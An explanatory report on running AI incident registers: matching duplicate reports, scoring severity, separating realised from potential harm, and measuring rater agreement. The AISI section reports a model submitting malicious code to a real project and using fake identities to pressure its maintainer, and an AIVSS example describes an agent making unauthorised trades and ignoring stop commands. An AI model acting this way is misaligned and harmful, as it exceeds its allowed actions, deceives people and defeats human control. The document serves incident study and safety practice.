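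Social media posts need a different approach because they are short and often leave out the date of the event. *Scheming in the wild* started with 895 posts and first grouped those with similar wording. It then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. A person reviewed 14 incidents that had gone viral. Merging groups this way could undercount incidents, because two users who lost files to the same product in the same month would match on product, action and date, and might well describe the loss in similar words.

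### Tests on the AIID

The AIID has had software to help its editors since 2022. In *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022) describe a tool that computes an embedding of each new report and compares it with the average embedding of the reports in each existing incident. When they removed a report from the database and used the tool to find its incident, it chose the correct one about 94% of the time. It did worse on short texts. It may also have favoured incidents that already had many reports, which would make it less likely to match an incident's second report to its first.

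In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test on 815 incidents with 3,805 reports. They trained several models on 75% of the reports, used 12.5% to adjust them, and tested them on the remaining 475. For each test report, the software ranked all the incidents by how closely their titles and descriptions matched the report.

| Method | Correct incident in the top three | Correct incident in the top ten |
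|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Best embedding model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% | 99.0% |

BM25 is a standard search formula that, like TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare words. Of the invented company's 240 reports, 60 are the first report of an incident and 180 are later ones. If the company's software performed equally well, its list of three incidents would omit the correct one for about three of those 180 later reports. With keyword search, the list would omit it for about 75.

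Results would probably be somewhat worse in practice. The average incident in the data had more than four reports, so the training data usually included other reports of the same incident. Editors may also have written the incident summaries after reading the test reports. The model would have neither advantage with an incident that is only a day old.

Russo and colleagues also trained the model on reports in chronological order, starting with the oldest 571 and adding 571 at a time. They used the same test reports in every round, and the correct incident was in the top three 92.1%, 94.0%, 88.3%, 95.3% and 95.3% of the time. They describe this as consistent improvement, but the rate fell in the third round. The last round used as many training reports as the main experiment and still scored about three percentage points lower. For the invented company, a rate of 95.3% would mean eight or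 nine misses instead of three. The experiment doesn't fully test how well the model would work on future reports, because only the training reports were in chronological order.

The biggest gap in the test is that every report in it belonged to an incident already in the database. The test never included a new incident, and the software couldn't have flagged one, because it always returns a ranked list of existing incidents. In the AIID, about one report in four is the first of its incident, as in the invented company's register. For each of these, the software would list three wrong matches, and a busy editor might accept one. The test by Broce and colleagues appears to have the same gap.

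A company can test how the software handles reports of new incidents by removing some incidents from its register, along with all their reports. It then feeds the reports back in and counts how often the software attaches the first report of a removed incident to an unrelated one. The company can also use the results to set the similarity score below which the software should return "no match".

### Lessons from drug safety

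Drug regulators have worked on this problem for much longer and with far more reports. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, had 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a program called vigiMatch since 2014 to find duplicates in VigiBase when looking for new side effects.

vigiMatch compares the details of two reports, such as the patient's age and sex, the dates, the drugs and the side effects. Each detail on which they agree adds to a score according to the formula

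log [ P(agreement if the reports describe the same case) / P(agreement if they describe different cases) ]

Suppose one report in 10,000 mentions a certain drug. If two reports describe different cases, the probability that both mention it is 1/10,000 squared. If they describe the same case, the probability is about 1/10,000, ignoring errors in the records. The second probability is 10,000 times the first, so the match adds 4, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, to the pair's score. A drug that appears in one report in ten would add only 1. Disagreements lower the score, and missing details leave it unchanged. In an AI register, a shared court case number would count for much more than a shared mention of ChatGPT.

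The original version calculated each drug's frequency from reports worldwide, which caused serious errors in some countries. A drug that is rare worldwide may be common in a country with a mass treatment programme, where thousands of people take it in the same week, so reports about two unrelated patients look like duplicates. Barrett and colleagues built a new version that uses each country's own frequencies, reads dates from the free text, and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence. They compared both versions in three countries, and a doctor checked 15 of the pairs each version flagged.

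| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Pairs flagged by old version | 42,933 | 1,969 | 30 |
| Pairs flagged by new version | 409 | 137 | 21 |
| True duplicates in 15 pairs, old version | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| True duplicates in 15 pairs, new version | 6 | 13 | 6 |

In country A, removing everything the old version flagged would have deleted 30% of the reports. The samples are small, but none of the 15 pairs the doctor checked was a real duplicate.

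AI incident databases could make the same mistake. The word "Kosovo" is rare across the AIID, so TF-IDF would count it as strong evidence of a match, but it doesn't help identify duplicates among the 15 or more incidents from Kosovo that the AIID added in mid-2026. The same problem affects the name of a new product in the weeks after its launch. Software should calculate how rare a word is among reports that share a place, product and period.

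Barrett and colleagues fed the new version random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100, which took 20.5 billion pairs for drugs. Of the 100 flagged drug pairs, 54 were true duplicates, compared with 41 for the old version. Of the 100 flagged vaccine pairs, 92 were. Recall on duplicates that regulators had confirmed ranged from 40% to 86% for drugs and from 80% to 85% for vaccines. Many of the false matches were between reports that were related in some other way. Two team members labelled the flagged pairs separately, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

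After a decade of use and a major redesign, nearly half of the drug reports flagged as suspected duplicates are not duplicates. This error rate is tolerable if a person reviews the matches or an analyst can switch the filter off, but deleting reports on this basis would be reckless. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre calls the flagged reports suspected duplicates and warns analysts to take care with mass campaigns such as tuberculosis treatment.

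The low recall is partly due to missing information. National regulators know more about each patient than they share with VigiBase, so even a person who had only the shared version could not recognise some of the duplicates the regulators had confirmed. Anyone who combines public AI incident databases has the same problem. A company has the conversation numbers and account details, so it should find its duplicates before it removes those details and shares the reports.

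Regulators also look for duplicates more than once. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a 2024 review, collects recommendations to prioritize screening when new reports arrive and to repeat it routinely afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration applies its own algorithm to all past and incoming reports, according to HHS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*. Rechecking old reports makes sense for an AI register too, because a new report can reveal that two older ones describe the same event.

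The simplest measure in *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* is to give each case a unique number that stays the same when the report moves between organisations. This requires no similarity scores. The invented company could give the user who complained about the painkiller advice an incident number and ask for it in all later correspondence. If the lawyer's letter includes the number, staff can file it with Monday's complaint straight away.

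## Giving an incident a severity score

Once staff have filed the lawyer's letter and Monday's complaint as one incident about painkiller advice, someone has to score its severity. Companies tend to use this score to choose what to fix first and whom to wake at night, and sometimes to show how far they trust the report. A score used for all of these purposes is hard to interpret, because a 3 could mean a serious injury with doubtful evidence or a trivial fault that will probably happen again tomorrow.

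### What belongs in the score

A severity score often includes six things: how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, how likely it is to recur, how urgent it is, and how certain it is that the AI played a part.

A severity score should reflect the depth and reversibility of the harm. If a bank's AI system wrongly freezes a customer's account, a day without money is a smaller harm than missing a mortgage payment and losing the house.

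The number of people affected is harder to score. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), planned to treat severity and spread as two dimensions. Separating them prevents a headcount from hiding a severe harm to one person. Suppose that one of the 12 customers in the invented company's data leak saw the new address of a former partner he had abused. That exposure would matter more than the other 11 together. But a scale that ignores numbers would rate one stolen password the same as a million. The sensible compromise is to let the number of people raise the score and also to record the number itself, so that readers can see what determined the score.

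The severity score should not include the likelihood of recurrence. If an AI system's painkiller advice makes a user ill and engineers then correct it, the same harm is unlikely to happen again, but the user is just as ill. If recurrence counted towards severity, the company could improve its record of past harm by fixing things afterwards. Recurrence does matter for setting priorities, so engineers can consider it alongside severity when they decide what to fix first.

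Urgency changes even faster. The leak was most urgent in its first few minutes, when few people had seen anything and quick action could still protect the rest. Three hours later the harm was greater, but the leak was no longer urgent because no further harm could be prevented.

Including certainty about the AI's role can give a death the same severity score as a trivial fault. It is still the most tempting of the six to include, because a high score seems unfair when the chatbot may not have caused the harm. Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* proposes a confidence factor that can lower a score but never raise it. In a simple version, a death with a severity of 5 and a 20% chance that the chatbot contributed would score 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as a proven but trivial fault. The company would then be least likely to investigate the deaths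 with the most uncertain causes. Singh's method is one author's proposal, published to stop anyone patenting the idea, and companies don't have to copy this part of it.

It's better to record the AI's role separately from severity, for example as established, probable, possible or ruled out. Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm if it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently, even if the AI was not the only cause. They apply this test to a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. The train used AI, but the crash was not an AI harm because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 passes the test, because its software struggled to recognise people crossing outside a marked crossing. An incident that fails the test is removed from the register, but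 one that might pass keeps its full severity score until the AI's role is known.

### The scale behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker

CSET first tried rating each incident as a whole on one scale. In 2021 its annotators applied five levels, from negligible to critical, to 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the results are still on the database's *CSETv0* page. They rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and called 16 unclear, so at most one was critical. Only the severe and critical levels cover deaths, but the annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents, so at least one fatal incident must have been given a lower rating or none.

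Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 framework dropped the overall rating and left severity to future work. It separates tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, about which reasonable people often disagree. In one incident they discuss, a football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some would call this a disappointment, while others would say the referee suffered emotional distress.

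Their framework has ten suggested categories of harm, five of each kind. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) added five levels to each category, with measurable criteria where possible, and had an LLM apply them to the AIID. The result became the severity scale of the MIT AI Incident Tracker. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave experts the version below when it asked them to forecast the harm from 24 AI risks. The tracker's wording may differ in places.

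| Category | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None to minor injuries | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | None, or brief local disruption | Moderate to significant local disruption | Regional disruption, or failure of a critical service | Regional to national collapse | Continental to global collapse |
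| Property damage | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Direct financial loss | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Environment | None, or minor and reversible | Moderate to significant, at least partly reversible | Long-term, up to damage to a whole ecosystem | Ecosystem collapse, irreversible loss of habitat | Continental devastation to global collapse |
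| Toxic or malicious content | None to moderately offensive | Highly offensive, up to misinformation affecting thousands | Targeted harassment, up to incitement affecting thousands | Large coordinated attacks, up to mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |
| Differential treatment | None to noticeable bias | Clear to systemic discrimination | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Systemic oppression worldwide |
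| Human and civil rights | None to limited restrictions | Significant to severe restrictions, affecting thousands | Major to widespread violations, affecting thousands | Systematic violations, affecting up to millions | Complete abolition of rights |
| Democratic norms | None to minor violations | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Global collapse of democracy |
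| Privacy | None, or a contained breach of basic data | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Over 1 million people, up to collapse of privacy in a society | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

The MIT AI Incident Tracker had 13 harm categories in December 2026, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to its *Harm Taxonomy*.

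The table covers everything from an insult to the end of humanity in five levels, so each level is broad. Most of the financial levels span a factor of 100, and one death and 99 deaths both score 3. The labels can also mislead anyone who sees them without the definitions. A crash that leaves someone paralysed for life is "minor" because nobody died, and election interference is also "minor". Reversibility counts only in the environmental row. The financial row uses absolute sums, so a scam that takes a pensioner's entire savings of $9,000 is "negligible". A loss of $50 billion has no level, because it falls between levels 4 and 5.

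These choices are reasonable for forecasting, where the experts had to compare catastrophes with everyday harms. They suit a company's register less well, because nearly every incident would be level 1 or 2. The invented company therefore uses smaller steps at the bottom of its scale, shown here for physical harm.

| Company's level | Physical harm | Level on the MIT scale |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | None, or too slight to need care | 1 |
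| 2 | Minor injury that the person treats at home | 1 |
| 3 | Injury that needs a doctor | 2 |
| 4 | Hospital stay or lasting injury | 2 |
| 5 | Death | 3 or higher |

Anyone who quotes a severity score should also name the scale, because a level 5 in this company's register and a level 5 in the tracker differ by at least a million deaths.

On the MIT scale, level 1 covers both minor harm and incidents with no reported harm of that type. A reader who sees a 1 for physical harm can't tell whether someone was bruised, no one was hurt, or the news report never mentioned injuries. A register should have separate entries for "none" and "unknown" in each category.

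### Scoring a flaw and scoring an event

Security teams have scored severity for much longer than AI companies have, so it is natural to borrow their method. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the security organisation FIRST, rates a software flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much that would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

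The arithmetic is easiest to see in version 3.1. Suppose the invented company's website has a flaw that lets an attacker read a user's conversations if the user clicks on a link. The attacker can work over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77) and no account (0.85), but does need the victim to do something (0.62). The standard multiplies these values by a constant:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

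A total loss of confidentiality counts as 0.56, and in this case integrity and availability are unaffected:

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum is 6.43, which the standard rounds up to 6.5, a "medium" flaw. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a table of scores based on experts' comparisons of kinds of flaw, but the inputs are similar. Suppliers can also record how urgent a flaw is and how well a system recovers from an attack, neither of which affects the score. This is a good precedent for recording urgency separately from severity in an incident register.

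The flaw's basic CVSS score is 6.5 when an engineer finds it and nobody has been hurt, and it stays 6.5 if thieves later use the flaw to steal two million people's conversations. On the MIT scale, the theft is a level 4 privacy incident, but there is no incident to rate until it happens. CVSS can't score the painkiller advice, which put a user at risk but involved no attacker or breach.

CVSS fits flaws in AI agents, which plan and act through other software, poorly for another reason. The same weakness is more dangerous in an agent that can send emails and delete files than in a program that can only display text. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, is developing a scoring system called AIVSS for this problem. Huang (2026) announced the latest version on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The method is probably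 still changing, since the version number is below 1.0.

AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score for the underlying flaw. The assessor then rates ten factors that could make an agent amplify the damage, and the method combines them into an agentic risk score. It also applies a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The accompanying guide describes ten core risks, starting with tool misuse and access control violations. In one example, a trading agent misreads an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to stop. It has no independent kill switch, so staff have to cut its network connection.

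The result is still a rating of a weakness in a particular setting. The mitigation factor shows why it would make a poor incident score. A company that installs a kill switch can reasonably give the flaw a lower repair priority, but the switch doesn't recover money the agent has already lost. An incident record can include a CVSS or AIVSS score for the flaw behind the event, if there was one, as long as nobody converts it into a severity level.

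### Combining several kinds of harm

An incident often causes more than one kind of harm, but managers usually want a single score. Suppose incident A is a leak of 900,000 people's records. Criminals use the data to steal $2 million and harass some of the victims, and thousands of people suffer major violations of their rights. Incident A scores 3 in four categories on the MIT scale. Incident B, a leak of 1.1 million people's records with no known consequences, scores 4 in one category.

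The simplest rule is to use the highest category score. Experts in MIT FutureTech's survey were told to do this when a risk could cause several types of harm, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker can sort incidents by their highest score. Another option is to add up the scores, counting unaffected categories as zero. Singh's method is a compromise: it starts with the highest score and adds half the sum of the others, but the added amount can't exceed a fixed maximum. Suppose that maximum is 0.9. Incident A starts at 3, and its other scores add up to 9. Half of that is 4.5, which is over the maximum, so the method adds only 0.9 and the final score is 3.9.

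| Rule | Incident A | Incident B | Ranked higher |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Highest score | 3 | 4 | B |
| Sum of scores | 12 | 4 | A |
| Highest plus half the rest, capped at 0.9 | 3.9 | 4 | B |

The sum arguably ranks these two incidents correctly. Incident A did far more damage, and B ranks above it under the other rules only because its leak passed the threshold of a million people.

The sum is the worst of the three to use as a general rule, though. Six trivial harms scored 1 each add up to 6, which outranks a single catastrophe scored 5. The total also depends on how finely the categories are divided. When the tracker went from ten categories to 13, a sum could rise without any change in what happened to the victims. A sum would also count some harms twice. Hoffmann and Frase point out that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment, which leads to financial loss, and a sum would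 add all of these.

Singh's cap prevents small harms from overtaking a large one. Because it is below 1, an incident whose worst harm is at level 3 can never reach 4. On a five-level scale, however, the cap does most of the work. A second harm at level 2 would add 1.0, which already exceeds the limit. An incident with a 3 and a 2 therefore scores 3.9, the same as incident A with its four 3s. The rule shows that there was more than one harm and very little else. (Singh applies it to weighted categories, where it may discriminate better.)

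The highest score also loses information, but it is easy to understand, and what it leaves out is easy to add back. The register could list Incident A as "3, in four categories", with a link to the full list of scores. A reviewer who sees that entry next to "4, in one category" at least knows to check the order. The MIT AI Incident Tracker offers something similar in *High Severity Multiple Categories*, a separate view of incidents that did serious harm of several kinds.

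All three rules assume that a 3 in one category is about as bad as a 3 in another. Mylius explicitly doesn't claim this for the MIT scale, which is meant to compare harms within a category. The table gives the same score to exposing the data of 2,000 people and killing 50. A company that wants to use the highest score has to make its levels comparable across categories first. One way is to define each level by the response it should trigger. If the company would call its chief executive at midnight about a hospital stay but not about 2,000 leaked email addresses, the two don't belong on the same level.

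### Why averages of severity levels mislead

Severity levels are ordered, but they don't measure how much worse one level is than another. Level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unknown amount, just as first and second place in a race can be a metre or a lap apart. Averaging severity levels is therefore a mistake, because it assumes that all the steps are equal.

Average severity can fall even when a company has more serious incidents. The invented company's 45 incidents last quarter had an average severity of 1.82, and its 60 incidents this quarter averaged 1.78. This quarter it had one more incident at level 4 than last quarter and its first at level 5, but the average fell only because it also had ten more incidents at level 1.

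If the company had numbered its levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, treating each level as twice as bad as the one below, the average would rise from 2.18 to 2.30, even though the incidents and the order of the levels are the same. Whether average severity goes up or down therefore depends on numbers chosen for convenience. On the MIT scale, even doubling would understate the differences in financial loss, because most levels cover a hundredfold range.

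Adding levels together or halving them makes the same assumption. OWASP attaches a caveat about ordered scales to AIVSS, and the 3.9 in the table above needs one too. That score is useful for sorting a list, but it doesn't mean that incident A was nine-tenths of the way from level 3 to level 4. Using the highest score avoids the problem because it requires only the order of the levels. For a group of incidents, the safe summary is the number of incidents at each level. If the company knows the actual losses in dollars or days in hospital, it can add and average those.

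### Harm that happened and harm that could have

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

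UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It describes them as a few connected behaviours rather than 19 incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. The two counts are compatible because the tenth run involved an OpenAI model.

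Realised severity is the harm that occurred, and here it was very low. In August the institute wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", though some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. That wording allowed for harm that nobody had found yet. By October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated that the models had caused no real-world harm. A register would have shown a provisional score of 1 in August and could have confirmed it in October.

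A score of 1 alone would rank this event with a rude chatbot reply, but the institute called it "a serious incident". A second score for potential severity can capture this by rating the harm that could credibly have followed. Deciding what is credible is difficult because one can imagine a way for almost any fault to end in catastrophe. A workable rule is to identify what stopped the harm and suppose that it had failed, with everything else unchanged.

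In an example from CSET's taxonomy, a self-driving car runs a red light because the sun is in its sensors, and a pedestrian jumps out of the way. Without the jump, the pedestrian would have been injured or killed, so the potential severity is high. If the junction had been empty, nothing would have been needed to prevent an injury. An assessor would have to invent a pedestrian, and would then be scoring a hazard rather than a near miss.

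If the maintainer in the AISI case had not refused, the damage would have depended on how many people installed the altered project and how soon someone noticed. A cleanup bill of $500,000 would be a 2 on the MIT scale and one of $5 million a 3, so "2 to 3, provisional" is a defensible entry until someone counts the users. The institute judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. This assessment is worth recording next to the score, because two near misses can have the same potential severity even if a technical barrier stopped one and an alert volunteer stopped the other.

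Some of what made the case alarming belongs in neither score. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", which is a judgement of the model's conduct, not of its effects. The chance of a recurrence is also a separate matter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay of the situation in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked separately, it said that doing so would harm real people. Most of the other models tested had the same inconsistency to some degree. These results make a recurrence look more likely, at least with the filters off, so they matter when deciding what to fix first. They don't affect either score, because they don't change what happened in July or what would have happened if the maintainer had clicked "approve".

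CSET's 2021 scale combined actual and potential harm in one rating. Its definition of severe harm covered a small number of people who "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a fatal crash and a near miss could get the same rating. A separate field recorded whether harm had occurred or had only come close, but the annotators marked it unclear for 44 of the 100 incidents, so readers could not tell which of those had caused harm and which were near misses.

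### A scoring procedure

The invented company could score each incident as follows:

1. Write down the facts of the harm before choosing a number: who suffered it, how many people there were, what happened to them and whether it can be undone.
2. Record how certain it is that the AI contributed, and leave the severity alone.
3. Rate the realised harm in each category, with "none" and "unknown" as possible answers.
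4. Name whatever stopped the harm or kept it from getting worse, and rate what would have followed without it.
5. Take the highest realised level and the highest potential level, and note how many categories reach each.
6. Mark both scores as provisional and set a date to look at them again.

The first step comes from Mylius's experience with the tracker. In his system, an LLM first lists the harms in the reports, and a second request rates them using only that list. He separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. People are probably no better at ignoring such commentary. The tool also stores a short reason for each decision, which makes errors easier to trace. Human reviewers can write a one-sentence reason too, which will also help when two of them disagree, as they often do.

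Provisional scores need a rule for missing facts, since the first report rarely has them all. If staff enter 1 until they have proof of something worse, the most serious incidents will start at the bottom of the queue. If they always assume the worst, everything starts at the top. The company can let the realised score stay unknown and rely on the potential score in the meantime, using the worst outcome that fits the evidence so far. Here is how that might work for the painkiller incident, on the company's own scale:

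| When | What staff learn | Realised | Potential | Status |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Monday | The chatbot recommended twice the safe dose. The complaint doesn't say whether the user took it | Unknown | 5 | Provisional |
| Wednesday | The user took the tablets and felt sick at home | 2 | 5 | Provisional |
| Two weeks later | The lawyer's letter describes two nights in hospital | 4 | 5 | Provisional |
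| Six weeks later | Medical records confirm the stay, and a doctor advises that this dose could not credibly have killed the user | 4 | 4 | Confirmed |

As more facts came in, the realised score rose and the potential score fell. If the company had scored the incident only once, on Wednesday, its register would still list a hospital stay as a mild stomach upset. The OECD's severity labels have the same weakness because they are assigned only once.

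Staff should rescore an incident when a new report changes the number of victims or the outcome for any of them, or when an investigation establishes what stopped the harm. They should also rescore it on the date they set in step 6, even if nothing seems to have changed. A repair to the chatbot, an apology or a week with little press coverage is not a reason to rescore. The register should keep the old scores with their dates and reasons, so that people can tell a year later whether managers were slow to react to a score of 4 or were looking at a score of 2 at the time.

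An incident's score can also change because the scale was revised. If the company added a category for psychological harm in January, an incident from October could rise from 2 to 4 because reviewers could now rate its most serious harm. The company would then have to rescore its older incidents before comparing them with new ones, and every score should list the version of the scale used. Rescoring a whole register by hand is slow, so it is one of the better uses for an LLM. Mylius cites the need to reclassify old data under new schemes as a reason to automate the work.

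## Whether different raters give the same severity score

The painkiller incident rose from level 2 to level 4 because staff learned more about it. Scores can also differ when the facts are the same, because two reviewers read the same report differently. If Monday's reviewer would give a night in hospital a 4 and Thursday's reviewer would give it a 3, the score in the register depends partly on who was on duty.

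### Weighted kappa

The simplest check is to have two people score the same incidents and count how often they match. But this percentage treats a 2 against a 3 as no better than a 1 against a 5, and it gives credit for matches that would happen by chance. Weighted kappa corrects for both:

*κ* = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ)

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of incidents that the first reviewer put at level *i* and the second at level *j*. The share expected by chance, *e*ᵢⱼ, is the first reviewer's overall share of *i*s multiplied by the second's overall share of *j*s. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the cost of the disagreement. With squared weights and *K* levels, it is

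*w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*K* − 1)²

On a five-level scale, the penalty for disagreement is 1/16 when two raters give scores of 2 and 3, 9/16 when they give 1 and 4, and 1 when they give 1 and 5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Kappa also depends on how varied the incidents are. Suppose two reviewers score two sets of ten incidents:

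| | Varied incidents | Mostly mild incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Second reviewer | 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Observed disagreement | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.2125 | 0.01125 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.94 | −0.11 |

In both sets the reviewers disagree on two incidents, by one level each time. In the second set, two people who each assigned nine 1s and one 2 at random would agree about as often, so kappa shows no agreement beyond chance. Real ratings can give a similar result. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where people rated summaries of legal judgments, the weighted kappa for one quality was −0.11 even though 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and the rest were one point apart.

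A low kappa can reflect real disagreement between raters, even when they agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but their unweighted kappa was 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. When the data were rearranged so that passes and fails were about equally common, the same 88% agreement gave a kappa of 0.77. In the real data, however, 52 of the 53 agreements were passes, and the vets agreed on only one of the eight dogs that at least one of them failed.

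A register full of level 1 incidents can have the same problem. A company should therefore report exact agreement and kappa together, and separately report how often reviewers agree that an incident belongs at level 4 or 5.

### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity ratings are useful only if its LLM's judgment is about as good as a person's. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of this question. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports of ten incidents from the AIID, one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. They followed the same instructions as the LLM and used no outside information.

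The raters scored each incident's severity in ten categories of harm, which gave 100 severity ratings. They also chose a risk level under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable, and labelled the cause and type of risk. Then they discussed their differences and agreed on a single label for each rating.

Before the discussion, their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. By a common convention these count as "fair" and "moderate" agreement, although Kowalska and colleagues warn that such labels are somewhat arbitrary.

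MIT then compared eight models with the consensus. With the original instructions, several matched or beat the reviewers' figure of 0.31 on severity, led by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. On EU risk level, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where they had disagreed with the consensus, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' figure on all five sets of labels.

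The team also ran each model three times on each incident to see how often it gave the same answer. Average self-consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6.

### Whether the models match people

The pilot is too weak to establish MIT's conclusion that LLM classification "has comparable accuracy to the human baseline", or the similar claim that appears in the MIT AI Incident Tracker for its users.

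The main problem is that the pilot compared the two reviewers with each other but compared each model with the reviewers' consensus. The consensus is easier to match because discussion removes some of the individual mistakes. Suppose each reviewer's scores have an error variance of 1, and the errors are independent. The squared difference between the two reviewers then averages 2. If the consensus is roughly the average of their scores, its error variance is 0.5, so a model with an error variance of 1.5 would also have an average squared difference of 2 from the consensus. The model would appear to do as well as the reviewers even though its error variance was 50% larger. Real discussions don't just average two scores, so the models' true advantage could be larger or smaller.

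MIT could fix this without collecting new data by comparing each model with each reviewer's original ratings. Others have done so for different labels. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* sorts organisations' responses to incidents into categories. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, and the LLM had a kappa of 0.84 with one and 0.88 with the other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats its LLM as one more rater in a group. For incidents in which automated vehicles injured people, the average kappa was 0.69 between the LLM and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbot incidents, the averages were 0.81 and 0.68, but each average covers at most six pairs of raters.

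Human raters sometimes agree more with each other than an LLM agrees with them. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used an LLM to identify which work tasks an AI system was doing during an incident. Two researchers had a kappa of 0.89 with each other, but the LLM reached only 0.76 even against their consensus. None of these three comparisons involved severity.

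The pilot's sample of ten incidents is also very small. For labels with one rating per incident, such as the EU risk level, MIT acknowledges that a single changed incident moves exact agreement by ten percentage points. Severity has 100 ratings, but they come from the same ten incidents, so a reviewer who misreads one report could get several ratings wrong. Most incidents cause only a few kinds of harm, so many of the 100 ratings are probably 1s, which can push kappa down. The human figure also depends on which two people took part, and a different pair might have scored 0.1 or 0.5. With eight models and ten incidents, some models are likely to look good by luck.

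The team also tested the revised instructions for EU risk level on the same ten incidents whose errors had prompted the revisions, so the result may overstate how well the instructions work on new incidents. The severity result doesn't have this problem because it came from the original instructions. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for future checks.

Self-consistency is a poor measure of accuracy. A model that gave every incident a 1 would be 100% consistent but useless. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent model overall but among the closest to the consensus on severity. Running a model several times and taking the median score can reduce random variation, but it won't correct a consistent bias, such as always underrating psychological harm.

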